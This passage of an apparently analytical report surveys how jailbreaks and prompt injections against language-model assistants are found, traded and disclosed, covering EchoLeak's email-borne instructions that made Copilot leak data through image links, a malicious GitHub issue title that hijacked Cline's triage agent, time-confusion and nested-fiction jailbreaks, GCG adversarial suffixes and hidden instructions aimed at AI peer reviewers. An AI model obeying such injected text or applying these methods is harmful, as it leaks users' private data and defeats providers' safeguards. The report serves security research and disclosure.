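The sample warrants caution for several reasons. The paper describes a filter that reduces about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and 2,800 unique finds, which is hard to reconcile with 352 candidates in five months. X was among the monitored platforms but is missing from the breakdown of sources. The list of subreddits doesn't include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the forum devoted to jailbreaking. The search also covered only public discussions in English.

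Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests, more than they had planned, and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, the number of tests needed to run every readable file, duplicates included. If they did run every file, reposted prompts were counted more than once.

The scoring is even weaker. The team gave each find a risk score from 0 to 100 based on its potential harm, sophistication and popularity. At first, finds scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41. The team then redrew the boundaries between risk categories so that success rose from one category to the next. Because the scale was adjusted to fit these results, it needs to be tested on new data before anyone relies on it.

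The paper also gives success rates of 11.3% for low-risk finds and 16.9% for moderate ones, although no model's overall rate exceeded 4.1%. It doesn't explain the difference. The higher rates may count a rewritten prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models, since they are based on 22,152 tests (312 × 71).

No find scored above 47. The team takes this as a sign that people keep the most serious techniques private, which may be true, but a badly calibrated scale would give the same result. The team's rule was to notify providers within 48 hours of any find that scored 80 or more, so the rule didn't require it to report any of them.

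Shen's 68.5% and PrompTrend's 2.0% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that models became over thirty times safer in two years. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the largest and longest-lived families as users had written them, and counted any answer to the question as a success, including answers the model would have given anyway. Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each attack they found in 71 ways, and many of the rewrites may have ruined it. They counted only clearly harmful output as a success and classed another 44.9% of responses as "neutral", a category that includes partial compliance.

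PrompTrend counts each of a prompt's 71 rewritten forms separately, so if only one form worked on a model, it would record a success rate of 1.4%, even though an attacker would need only that form. Models probably did become harder to jailbreak between 2023 and 2025, but measuring by how much would require running the same prompts and questions on both generations, with the same definition of success.

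### Where the groups meet now

The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues described it, and over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that members had no warning. In its notice on the closed forum, Reddit cited its Rule 8, which prohibits interference with normal use of the site, but didn't say what members had done to break it.

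PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were moving to Discord and that some were putting their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. X also changed its terms from 15 January 2026 to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Pliny still announced the supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 on X in June.

The ban removed a large public archive and made jailbreaks a little harder for casual users to find. It probably made them harder for providers and researchers to find too. Shen and colleagues had collected 225 jailbreaks from that subreddit alone, and techniques shared on Discord can stay out of sight for a long time, as the "Anarchy" prompts did.

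Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms, found in 2026 that each platform had its own role. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios explained in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover techniques on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. They use X for promotion, posting links to the Discord groups. Aliapoulios called this last point more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. Because the company looks mainly at fringe platforms, it may overestimate their share of the activity.

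### Techniques for sale

Some people offer jailbreaks for sale. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a 16 June report by the security company ZeroFox, describes discussions of alleged jailbreaks for several models. ZeroFox also found offers for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel. The company warns that it can't always verify such information independently, and an offer alone doesn't show that the technique works.

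Techniques shared for free can become commercial products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that a user called Trim posted a tutorial with six named jailbreak methods on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, and that another member confirmed in a detailed reply that they worked. By 21 June, Trim had returned to the forum with a commercial tool that scanned websites for weaknesses and had the jailbreaks built in. The first 50 testers got free access. Trim claimed that one of the methods worked in 90% of attempts, but there is no other source for that figure. Trim also said that part of the tool came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, perhaps the text that Pliny had released earlier that month.

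Interest in jailbreaks is growing among criminals, but the more skilled ones may be switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was the biggest AI topic there, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Mentions of open-weight models also rose sharply. Nobody can ban users of these models or read their requests, and some forum members remove the safety training themselves.

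Sellers have also noticed that a downloaded model doesn't change, whereas a jailbreak for ChatGPT or Claude loses its value once the provider blocks it. In August 2026 somebody advertised a service called Luciferus on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The forum price was $35 to $75 a month, though the service's own website charged less. The seller claimed to have built a proprietary model, but researchers at the security company Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, a free model from Alibaba. When they asked it for a simple program to control somebody else's computer, it supplied code, which they didn't run.

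Buyers may get much less than they pay for. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports on a Russian study of WormGPT, a well-known "hacker AI". The researchers found that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and that it could not write self-modifying viruses as advertised. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid for a subscription. Most customers of such services are beginners who may not know that free models exist. One analyst told Vedomosti that customers are unlikely to ask the police for help getting a refund, because they were buying a tool for cyberattacks.

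## Security advisories and flaws in products

Security firms and independent researchers attack many of the same assistants as criminals do, but they report what they find and publish it under their own names. They usually test a named product. Ideally, its maker fixes the flaw and issues a CVE, and the finder then explains the attack in a blog post and perhaps a conference talk. Outsiders get dates, confirmation from the maker and enough detail to criticise the work, which is more than they get from a screenshot on X or an advertisement on Telegram.

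### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and passes it to a language model. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract.

Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, stole data through Copilot in a test. Ravia (2025) describes the attack for the company in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee asks Copilot about something that leads it to retrieve the email, Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information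 available to it and puts it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to click on a link or open an attachment.

Microsoft had installed defences against this kind of attack, including a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside websites and a rule limiting where the browser could load images from. The attack got past all of them. It could expose anything Copilot was working with at that moment, such as the conversation so far and any emails or files it had retrieved. Ravia knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent it.

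Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that his team spent about three months examining how Copilot works, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but more problems emerged in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim and Microsoft both made the flaw public on 11 June.

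A 90-day deadline would have expired in April, or on 1 May at the latest, and CERT/CC's 45-day default well before that. Aim chose to wait for a complete fix. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw, and said it had taken time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Waiting was probably the right decision for Copilot's customers, who could have done little with an early warning except stop using the product. It was less good for people using other assistants with similar weaknesses, whose makers didn't learn of Aim's research until June. Gruss hoped that publication would alert those companies to the problem.

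The finders and Microsoft gave different kinds of evidence. Ravia's post goes through the attack step by step and describes a working proof of concept, but it gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved the email or obeyed it. Microsoft's entry in the public CVE list, which GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence, as AI command injection that discloses information. It has no version number because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and every customer gets the current version. The entry is too brief to reconstruct the attack from, but it confirms that the flaw was real.

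Microsoft also told Goldman that the flaw hadn't affected any customers. It didn't explain how it had checked, and no one else could have searched its records for attacks. Aim said it knew of no victims, which adds little because Aim couldn't see other companies' data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either.

Assessors can also disagree about how severe a flaw is. On the usual scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which counts as critical, while staff at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. According to the score components listed by GCVE, Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the flawed component and, to a limited extent, tamper with data. The database's staff judged that an attacker could do neither.

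*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack of the same name, lists the defences it defeated and proposes others. The case study is useful, but it isn't a second, independent demonstration, because it relies on Aim's account of the attack and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a working product. This could suggest a real theft, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that there was no sign anyone had used the attack outside Aim's tests.

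### Jailbreaks with no single patch

CERT/CC published two notes in 2025 about jailbreaks that involved no stolen files and no faulty line of code for the providers to correct.

The researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak called Time Bandit in November 2024. It confused ChatGPT about which period of history a conversation was set in, so that it answered questions it should have refused. According to SC Media, Kuszmar went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December, according to its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which it published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

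CERT/CC's staff tried the jailbreak themselves. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed their prompt with a notice that it violated the usage policy, then answered it anyway. This jailbreak is better supported than most public ones because a second party reproduced it and described an odd failure that the provider could look for. The note says that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but doesn't say how or by how much. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder and said that the company was constantly working to make its models more robust.

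CERT/CC's note of 25 April 2025 was harder to write because it covered two jailbreaks and up to eight services. Kuszmar reported one, which hid the request inside nested fictional scenarios. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which began by asking a model how it should *not* reply. Almost the same wording worked on every service listed. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own, but thought the risk was greater because so many systems shared the weakness.

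| Company | Date notified (2025) | Days before publication | Reply shown in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft isn't on CERT/CC's list of notified companies, although its Copilot is among the affected services. X had only 17 days' notice before the technique became public. The finder and coordinator can wait for a patch when only one vendor is involved, as Aim did, but when there are seven, waiting for the slowest also delays the warning to everyone else.

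DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. The report had apparently included what looked like the model's internal settings and hidden instructions, which DeepSeek said were hallucinations. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak in one place and among the affected services in another. Both entries make some sense, because the company accepted that somebody could get its model to break its rules but didn't consider this a vulnerability.

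The note is also inconsistent about the other companies. In the solutions section, CERT/CC writes that vendors have provided statements and changed their services, but it lists six of the seven companies as not having sent one. The Time Bandit note has the same mismatch, with a quotation from OpenAI in the text but no statement in OpenAI's entry. Some companies may have replied by another route, so the table above doesn't prove that they ignored the report. But readers can't tell which services changed, when, or whether the jailbreaks still worked on them afterwards.

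A note like this can establish that many providers share a weakness and have been warned about it, but it can't point users to a fixed version to install. It also has to describe a jailbreak well enough for other providers to recognise it, which helps attackers too.

### Publishing when the vendor doesn't act

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, dealt more forcefully with slow companies. In August 2025, he used his blog, Embrace the Red, to publish a report on a different flaw nearly every day, mostly in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. He promised more than 20 posts in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace the Red, 2025). By the middle of the month, the posts covered ten products or groups of products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*, 2025). Many of the attacks were familiar forms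 of prompt injection, a problem Willison had named almost three years earlier.

Vendors had already fixed many of the flaws when Rehberger wrote about them. Where a vendor hadn't responded, he published anyway to encourage accountability and timely action, as he explains in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). He complained that some companies seemed unsure what to do about prompt injection but kept adding riskier features. He also wanted them to assess reports faster.

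The daily schedule made it harder to dismiss any one flaw as an isolated mistake. It also alerted both users and attackers to unrepaired products. The number of posts doesn't show how many products were still vulnerable, because the series mixed repaired and unrepaired flaws and several posts could cover the same product. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists three posts in a row about Devin, a coding agent that Rehberger had spent $500 to test. He later presented the research at conferences from Taiwan to Germany, where he argued that the industry was coming to accept insecure designs as normal and leaving users to deal with the consequences.

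A case from early 2026 involving Cline, a free coding tool, shows what can happen while a vulnerability report sits unread. Cline's makers had recently celebrated five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports, called issues, on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent, which could run commands, read the issue's title as part of its instructions. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, worked out that an attacker could use a malicious title to take over the agent, then steal the credentials used to release new versions of Cline and send harmful software to everyone who used the tool.

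Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's project, and the agent followed his instructions every time. By his account in *Clinejection* (2026), he reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email on 1 January. He followed up on 8 January, with the chief executive on 18 January, and again on 7 February, but got no substantive reply. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent the same day. The company later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

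Cline also tried to replace its credentials and told Khan on 11 February that it had replaced them all, but someone there had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the credential that still worked to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The release stayed available for about eight hours. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the program didn't start it. An attacker could have used the same access to install much more harmful software.

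The dates suggest that Khan's post did not lead to the break-in, though *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) raises the possibility that this was a case of full disclosure gone wrong. The article traces the break-in to a malicious issue title, and Enterprise Security Tech dates that issue to 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February. The attacker may still have learned from earlier publications, because another company had publicly described this kind of mistake and Khan had released a tool that automated a later stage of the attack. He thinks the attacker may have used that tool.

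Publishing the Cline flaw was easier to justify than publishing EchoLeak would have been before Microsoft fixed it. The private report had achieved nothing, and Cline's users could protect themselves by turning off automatic updates, as Khan advised. He could have given that advice without the full technical details, but a vaguer post might not have persuaded Cline to act within a day.

### Publicity, scores and CVE counts

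A working demonstration on a live product is strong evidence that a flaw exists, and confirmation from the maker strengthens it. It doesn't show that the flaw is new, that many people are at risk or that the finder's own product solves the problem, all of which security firms have a commercial reason to claim.

Aim sells protection for AI systems. Ravia ends his post by recommending the company's guardrails, which he says protect against this type of attack, but he gives no test results. Gruss told Goldman that he "would be terrified" if he were putting AI agents to work in a company. At the time, Aim was offering interim protection to clients who were doing so. The firm stood to gain from such alarm, though Gruss may well be right about the danger, since he had just broken into one of the most widely used assistants. Aim gave Fortune the story in advance, and according to the published times,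 Fortune's article appeared over an hour before the CVE entry.

The claim to be first is also somewhat overstated. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He considers this result predictable whenever a system can read private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send information out. Ravia's more careful wording is easier to defend. He writes that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could steal only limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

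Willison's warning held up the following year, when *SearchLeak* (2026), from another security firm, Varonis, described a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the victim had to click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and files on the attacker's behalf, and the stolen information again left in an image request, relayed through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft had closed the route that EchoLeak used, but another part of the product still combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The post ends by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration of Varonis' products.

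Microsoft's notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), came out on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis published. It labels the flaw "Critical" but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The database gave SearchLeak and EchoLeak the same score, while Microsoft's scores for the two were almost three points apart.

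Counting CVEs is an even worse way to compare companies, because a company that fixes flaws in its cloud service without telling anyone will have fewer CVEs than one that discloses the same number of fixes. Microsoft had already repaired SearchLeak when it issued the CVE, and explains in the notice that users don't need to do anything and that the notice is for transparency. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft had published three more for Copilot on 7 May, again after repairing the flaws on its own servers.

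CVEs also largely omit flaws in what a model will say. Neither of CERT/CC's jailbreak notes lists a CVE ID, although one covers eight services from most of the best-known providers. Someone who searched only for CVEs would find EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but not Time Bandit. FLARE-AI proposes a shared reporting system that would cover both kinds of flaw. For now, information on how easily a model can be made to give forbidden answers is mainly in research papers, most of which appear first as preprints.

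## Preprints on arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. A preprint about a jailbreak usually comes with more evidence than a screenshot or a security advisory. It names the models, gives a success rate over a known number of attempts, and often links to the code. But nobody at arXiv tests any of this before the paper appears, which usually happens within a day or two.

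### What arXiv checks before posting

Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at each submission. They check that it is in the right category, is written like a scholarly paper and would probably interest professional researchers. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator may screen 10 papers in about 10 minutes on a typical day. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online.

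A minute gives an arXiv moderator enough time to recognize a student's coursework, but far too little to run an attack or read the code. arXiv can reject a paper for falsified results, but only if someone notices them. A preprint therefore gets much the same check whether it claims a 5% or a 95% attack success rate.

arXiv's published reasons for declining papers include plagiarism, lack of originality and poor preparation. They don't mention working attacks, or failing to warn the company whose model the paper attacks. The list isn't exhaustive and arXiv can refuse anything, so a moderator could still stop a dangerous paper. Afterwards it is difficult to undo the decision. An announced paper joins the permanent record, and arXiv considers an author's request to remove it only if the person who submitted it had no legal right to do so. Someone who regrets a post on X can at least delete it.

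arXiv announces papers on a fixed timetable, set out in *Availability of submissions*. A paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday usually appears at 20:00 the same day. arXiv announces nothing on Fridays or Saturdays, so a paper submitted just after 14:00 on a Friday waits about 78 hours. Moderators can put a paper on hold if they want more time, and arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?* gives 48 hours as the usual limit for resolving these cases.

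Most papers in the security category appear within two working days, but papers on computers and society, which include some work on AI policy, can take weeks. A hold is awkward for researchers who have agreed a publication date with a provider, because they can't be certain that arXiv will meet it.

Fast posting doesn't guarantee readers, as Preamble found in 2022, when Goodside's tweets about prompt injection made the news and its own preprint didn't.

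### Tighter rules and more papers

In *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), arXiv announced that it would consider computer science review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. Review articles survey other people's research, and position papers argue for a point of view. The Decoder reported that arXiv had received large numbers of both, many of them generated with AI.

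The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research articles, so a team can still post a new jailbreak without waiting for peer review. Papers that compare existing jailbreaks or argue for a better way of reporting them must pass peer review first. This is a strange result for readers trying to keep up with the subject, but arXiv introduced the rule to save its moderators' time, not to regulate security research.

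Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has also required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address from a university or research institution used to be enough. The change makes arXiv harder to use for hobbyists on Discord, even those who know a great deal about jailbreaks, because they may not know anyone who can endorse them.

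In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for people who submit text from a language model without checking it. According to 404 Media, evidence that can lead to a ban includes references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's offer to make changes left in the text. These checks catch careless writing, but a carefully written paper with a badly measured attack success rate would pass them.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the latest rule, which took effect on 1 October. It limits each person to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once across all of arXiv. According to The Insider, a paper counts only against the co-author who uploads it, so a large research group can still post many papers by taking turns.

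arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the 20,569 of September 2024. At one minute each, screening them would take about 670 hours. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers, and told Gault (2026) that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

These totals don't show how many preprints are about jailbreaks, and any monthly figure would be a guess, because arXiv has no category for the subject. Papers on it are spread across security, language, machine learning and artificial intelligence. If they have kept pace with arXiv as a whole, about twice as many now appear each month as two years ago. They may have grown faster, since The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold, though many submissions never appear.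 Gault gives the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, but that is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.

### Searching for attacks, and borrowing them

Academics often find attacks by automated search. A program tries a large number of inputs, measures how close each comes to producing a forbidden answer, and uses the best ones to choose what to try next. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, write the goal as

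x* = argmax P(M(x) = y)

where *M* is the model, *x* is an input and *y* is the output the attacker wants. The best input, *x**, is the one most likely to produce that output. Some programs need access to the model's internal numbers, which limits the search to models that researchers can download. Others use a second language model to write and revise the prompts, and only need to see the replies.

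The automated search has practical advantages over people exchanging prompts on Discord. It can run overnight and record every failure, which makes its success rate easy to calculate. However, it can also produce thousands of minor rewordings of the same attack.

The other approach is to turn something users have already discovered into a method that other researchers can repeat. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, for example, which appeared on 17 November 2022, did this with what Goodside had shown by hand in his tweets of 11 September.

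Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In October 2023, about nine months after DAN appeared on Reddit, Liu and colleagues posted *AutoDAN*, a preprint describing a program that evolved new versions of a handwritten prompt like DAN.

A delay of several months before publication gives a provider time to block the original prompt, so it may no longer be much of a threat when the preprint appears. The preprint can still be useful research if it explains why the prompt worked or shows that other models have the same weakness.

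### Zou and colleagues, July 2023

The best-known preprint about jailbreaks is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, released on 27 July 2023. Their method, known as GCG, searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a user can add to the end of a forbidden request to make a model answer it.

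Earlier jailbreaks had mostly depended on human ingenuity. Zou and colleagues claimed that they could generate an effectively unlimited number of jailbreaks automatically, and that a single string of text could work on many requests. They also found that strings developed on models anyone could download often worked on commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't see. They were unsure whether providers could ever fix the problem completely.

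They released their code and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests and texts for testing models, which made their work unusually easy to check and reuse. Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT the same day and reported that it worked exactly as described. That was only one attempt, but it shows that the examples weren't invented or carefully staged.

Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. *Wired* reported on 1 August that the companies had blocked the examples in the paper but didn't know how to stop such attacks in general. Either the block hadn't reached the version of ChatGPT that Willison used, or it didn't cover his string. Blocking individual strings offered little protection because anyone with the code could generate more.

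The *New York Times* covered the paper on the day it appeared. All three companies told reporters they were working to make their models more resistant. This was probably true, but it committed them to very little. Zou and colleagues defended full publication, arguing that the technique was simple to implement and that a determined group would have found it anyway.

"Universal" and "transferable" need some qualification. In the researchers' tests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2. They suggested that it worked well on OpenAI's models because they had developed the strings on Vicuna, a free model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. If so, models less closely related to Vicuna would be harder to attack.

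Later research supported this more cautious reading. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested strings of this type on 13 freely available models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were much harder to attack than models trained only on examples of good answers. These tests didn't cover the commercial chatbots, so they don't contradict the original result for GPT-3.5, but they show that a string that works on one model may fail on another.

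The paper has lasted better as a method and a test than as a threat to any particular chatbot.

### How researchers choose what to attack

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews that two of the researchers conducted with 22 people who create or use datasets for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. To find participants, they searched two websites where researchers share data and code, identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations.

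Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, one was still at high school, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The group is much less varied than the one Inie and colleagues had interviewed three years earlier, partly because the new study looked for people with published datasets.

Many participants became interested after seeing what ordinary users were doing. One had read conversations on Reddit in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another found an online community where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, and collected their posts to study how people attack a model by hand. Techniques can move from forums into papers this way, but only if the forum is open.

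Others started with a technical problem that suited their training. Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. They wanted to cover as many of those prompts as they could without testing near-duplicates, and some worried about the cost of sending so many requests to a commercial model. The other two treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or contradictions.

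Outside events also influenced participants' choices. One wanted to test models against the European Union's AI Act, and another had entered a red-teaming competition in 2024 and expanded the work into larger projects. Several cared most about how weaknesses would be fixed afterwards. One of them complained that many attacks don't scale and only capture narrow behaviours.

These preferences affect which attacks get studied. Nineteen of the participants worked on single prompts and only three on longer conversations, although participants said that good red teaming should cover both. Single prompts are easier to automate and score. Emotional manipulation of the kind Valen Tagliabue practises is hard to carry out in one message and hard to score as a percentage.

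The study can't show how common each motive is among jailbreak researchers in general. It excluded people who worked only on images or security exploits, and choosing participants by downloads and citations favoured those whose problems were already popular. It also covers people who build and use datasets, some of whom may never have published a new attack.

One participant, a postdoctoral researcher with a background in machine learning, was unenthusiastic about much of the field. He found that it was "all about rewriting prompts", which he thought contributed little technically.

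### The case against another jailbreak paper

Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, made the same complaint at greater length in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. He compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to beat one another's scores at recognising images. He thinks researchers now focus too much on slightly higher success rates and no longer learn much about why models fail.

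He distinguishes between discovering a new vulnerability and finding a better way to exploit an old one. It is well known that role play can get round a model's refusals, so researchers learn very little from another fictional scenario, even if it works 5% more often. The same goes for another way of encoding a request. He is also unimpressed by a small change that gets past a recent patch, because such patches don't repair the underlying weakness.

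As evidence, Rando points out that researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack and largely ignore its marginally improved successors. If those later papers had added much, researchers would be using them. This argument is good but not conclusive, because researchers also keep using old tests for convenience and for comparison with earlier results.

He also draws on the history of buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. By his account, the important work that followed the original paper on exploiting them found fundamentally different attacks or developed defences, and academics didn't publish hundreds of minor variations.

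Rando thinks researchers should need a very good reason to start another jailbreak project. He would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence its makers claim is robust, or one that examines a new kind of system, such as an AI agent. His argument is about scientific value rather than danger, so a paper could meet his standard and still be irresponsible to publish in full.

The ICLR Blogposts version of the essay includes several objections from other researchers. One is that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing. Rando agrees, but still thinks his questions are useful, particularly if researchers also ask colleagues what they think before starting.

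A better reply is that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. For a PhD student, a modest attack on a known weakness is a manageable first project, and most of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were students. Rando largely accepts this too, but he would prefer students to learn on problems where success would matter more.

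Small variations on known attacks can also help measure repairs. When Shen and colleagues reworded prompts that OpenAI had blocked, the prompts recovered part of their earlier success rate. Rando is right that anyone could have predicted some recovery, but a provider needs to know its size to decide whether a fix was good enough, and nobody could have predicted that. But regular tests of existing attacks could supply that figure without a new paper, or a new name, for each rewording.

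Rando's colleagues also suggested that the field might be making progress, since commercial systems have become harder to break. He agrees that they have, but attributes most of the improvement to extra components around closed models, and notes that people have broken all of them in some way. The 2026 leaderboard described earlier has evidence for both views. By its counts, another universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would be a routine result, while one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would pass Rando's test.

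An arXiv moderator can't be expected to apply that test in a minute. Rando addresses it partly to conference reviewers, who have time to ask whether an attack is new and can reject the paper if it isn't. The preprint may have been online for months by the time they review it.

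## Peer-reviewed publication

Computer scientists publish much of their work in the proceedings of annual conferences, and papers on attacking language models mostly go to conferences on security or machine learning. These include the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four highest-ranked security conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), among the largest in machine learning. Researchers in the same field review each submission, spending far longer on it than arXiv's moderators do. They criticise the paper and advise the organisers on whether to publish it.

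Both conferences let researchers post a preprint before or during review, so rejecting a paper doesn't keep the attack from the public if the researchers have already posted it.

### From submission to proceedings

USENIX takes papers for its August 2027 symposium in two rounds. For the first, researchers had until 18 August 2026 to register their paper's title and their names, and another week to submit the paper. Reviewers don't see the names. The first rejections were scheduled for 6 October. The remaining researchers have a week in November to answer their reviews, and decisions are due on 3 December.

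Reviewers can accept a paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the researchers make small changes within 12 days and a "shepherd" approves them. Reviewers could once ask for a major revision, but USENIX dropped that option for the 2026 symposium. A reviewer who wants an attack tested on a newer model can no longer delay the paper for a few months while the researchers run the test.

The 2026 call also required papers on attacks against machine learning to describe who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, how general the attack is and whether it is practical. The call lists jailbreaks and prompt injection as suitable subjects, but the organisers can reject a paper without review if it has no relevance to the security of computer systems more broadly. A paper on stealing email through an office assistant would easily meet this requirement, but one reporting a slightly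 higher success rate for a role-play prompt might not.

NeurIPS takes submissions once a year. Papers for 2026 were due on 6 May, and decisions were scheduled for 24 September. Reviewers had about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, according to NeurIPS guidelines for a track that follows the main conference's timetable. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6 and comment on its quality, clarity, significance and originality.

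The researchers can then answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. These answers may contain new results, but nobody can submit a revised paper at this stage, and the original version remains the basis for the decision (NeurIPS, 2026, *Main Track Handbook*).

Peer review has itself become a target for prompt injection, because a reviewer may ask a language model for help and the model will read the paper. Both conferences forbid researchers from hiding instructions in their submissions. NeurIPS also warns reviewers about a grey area, in which researchers word their papers so that a language model will judge them more favourably.

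These are the shortest delays that the two calendars allow:

| Route | Paper due | Decision | Publication | Time from submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027, first round | 25 August 2026 | 3 December 2026 | After final papers, due 14 January 2027 | Nearly 5 months |
| The same, with an embargo | 25 August 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 11 August 2027 | 11½ months |
| USENIX Security 2027, second round | 26 January 2027 | 6 May 2027 | 11 August 2027 | 6½ months |
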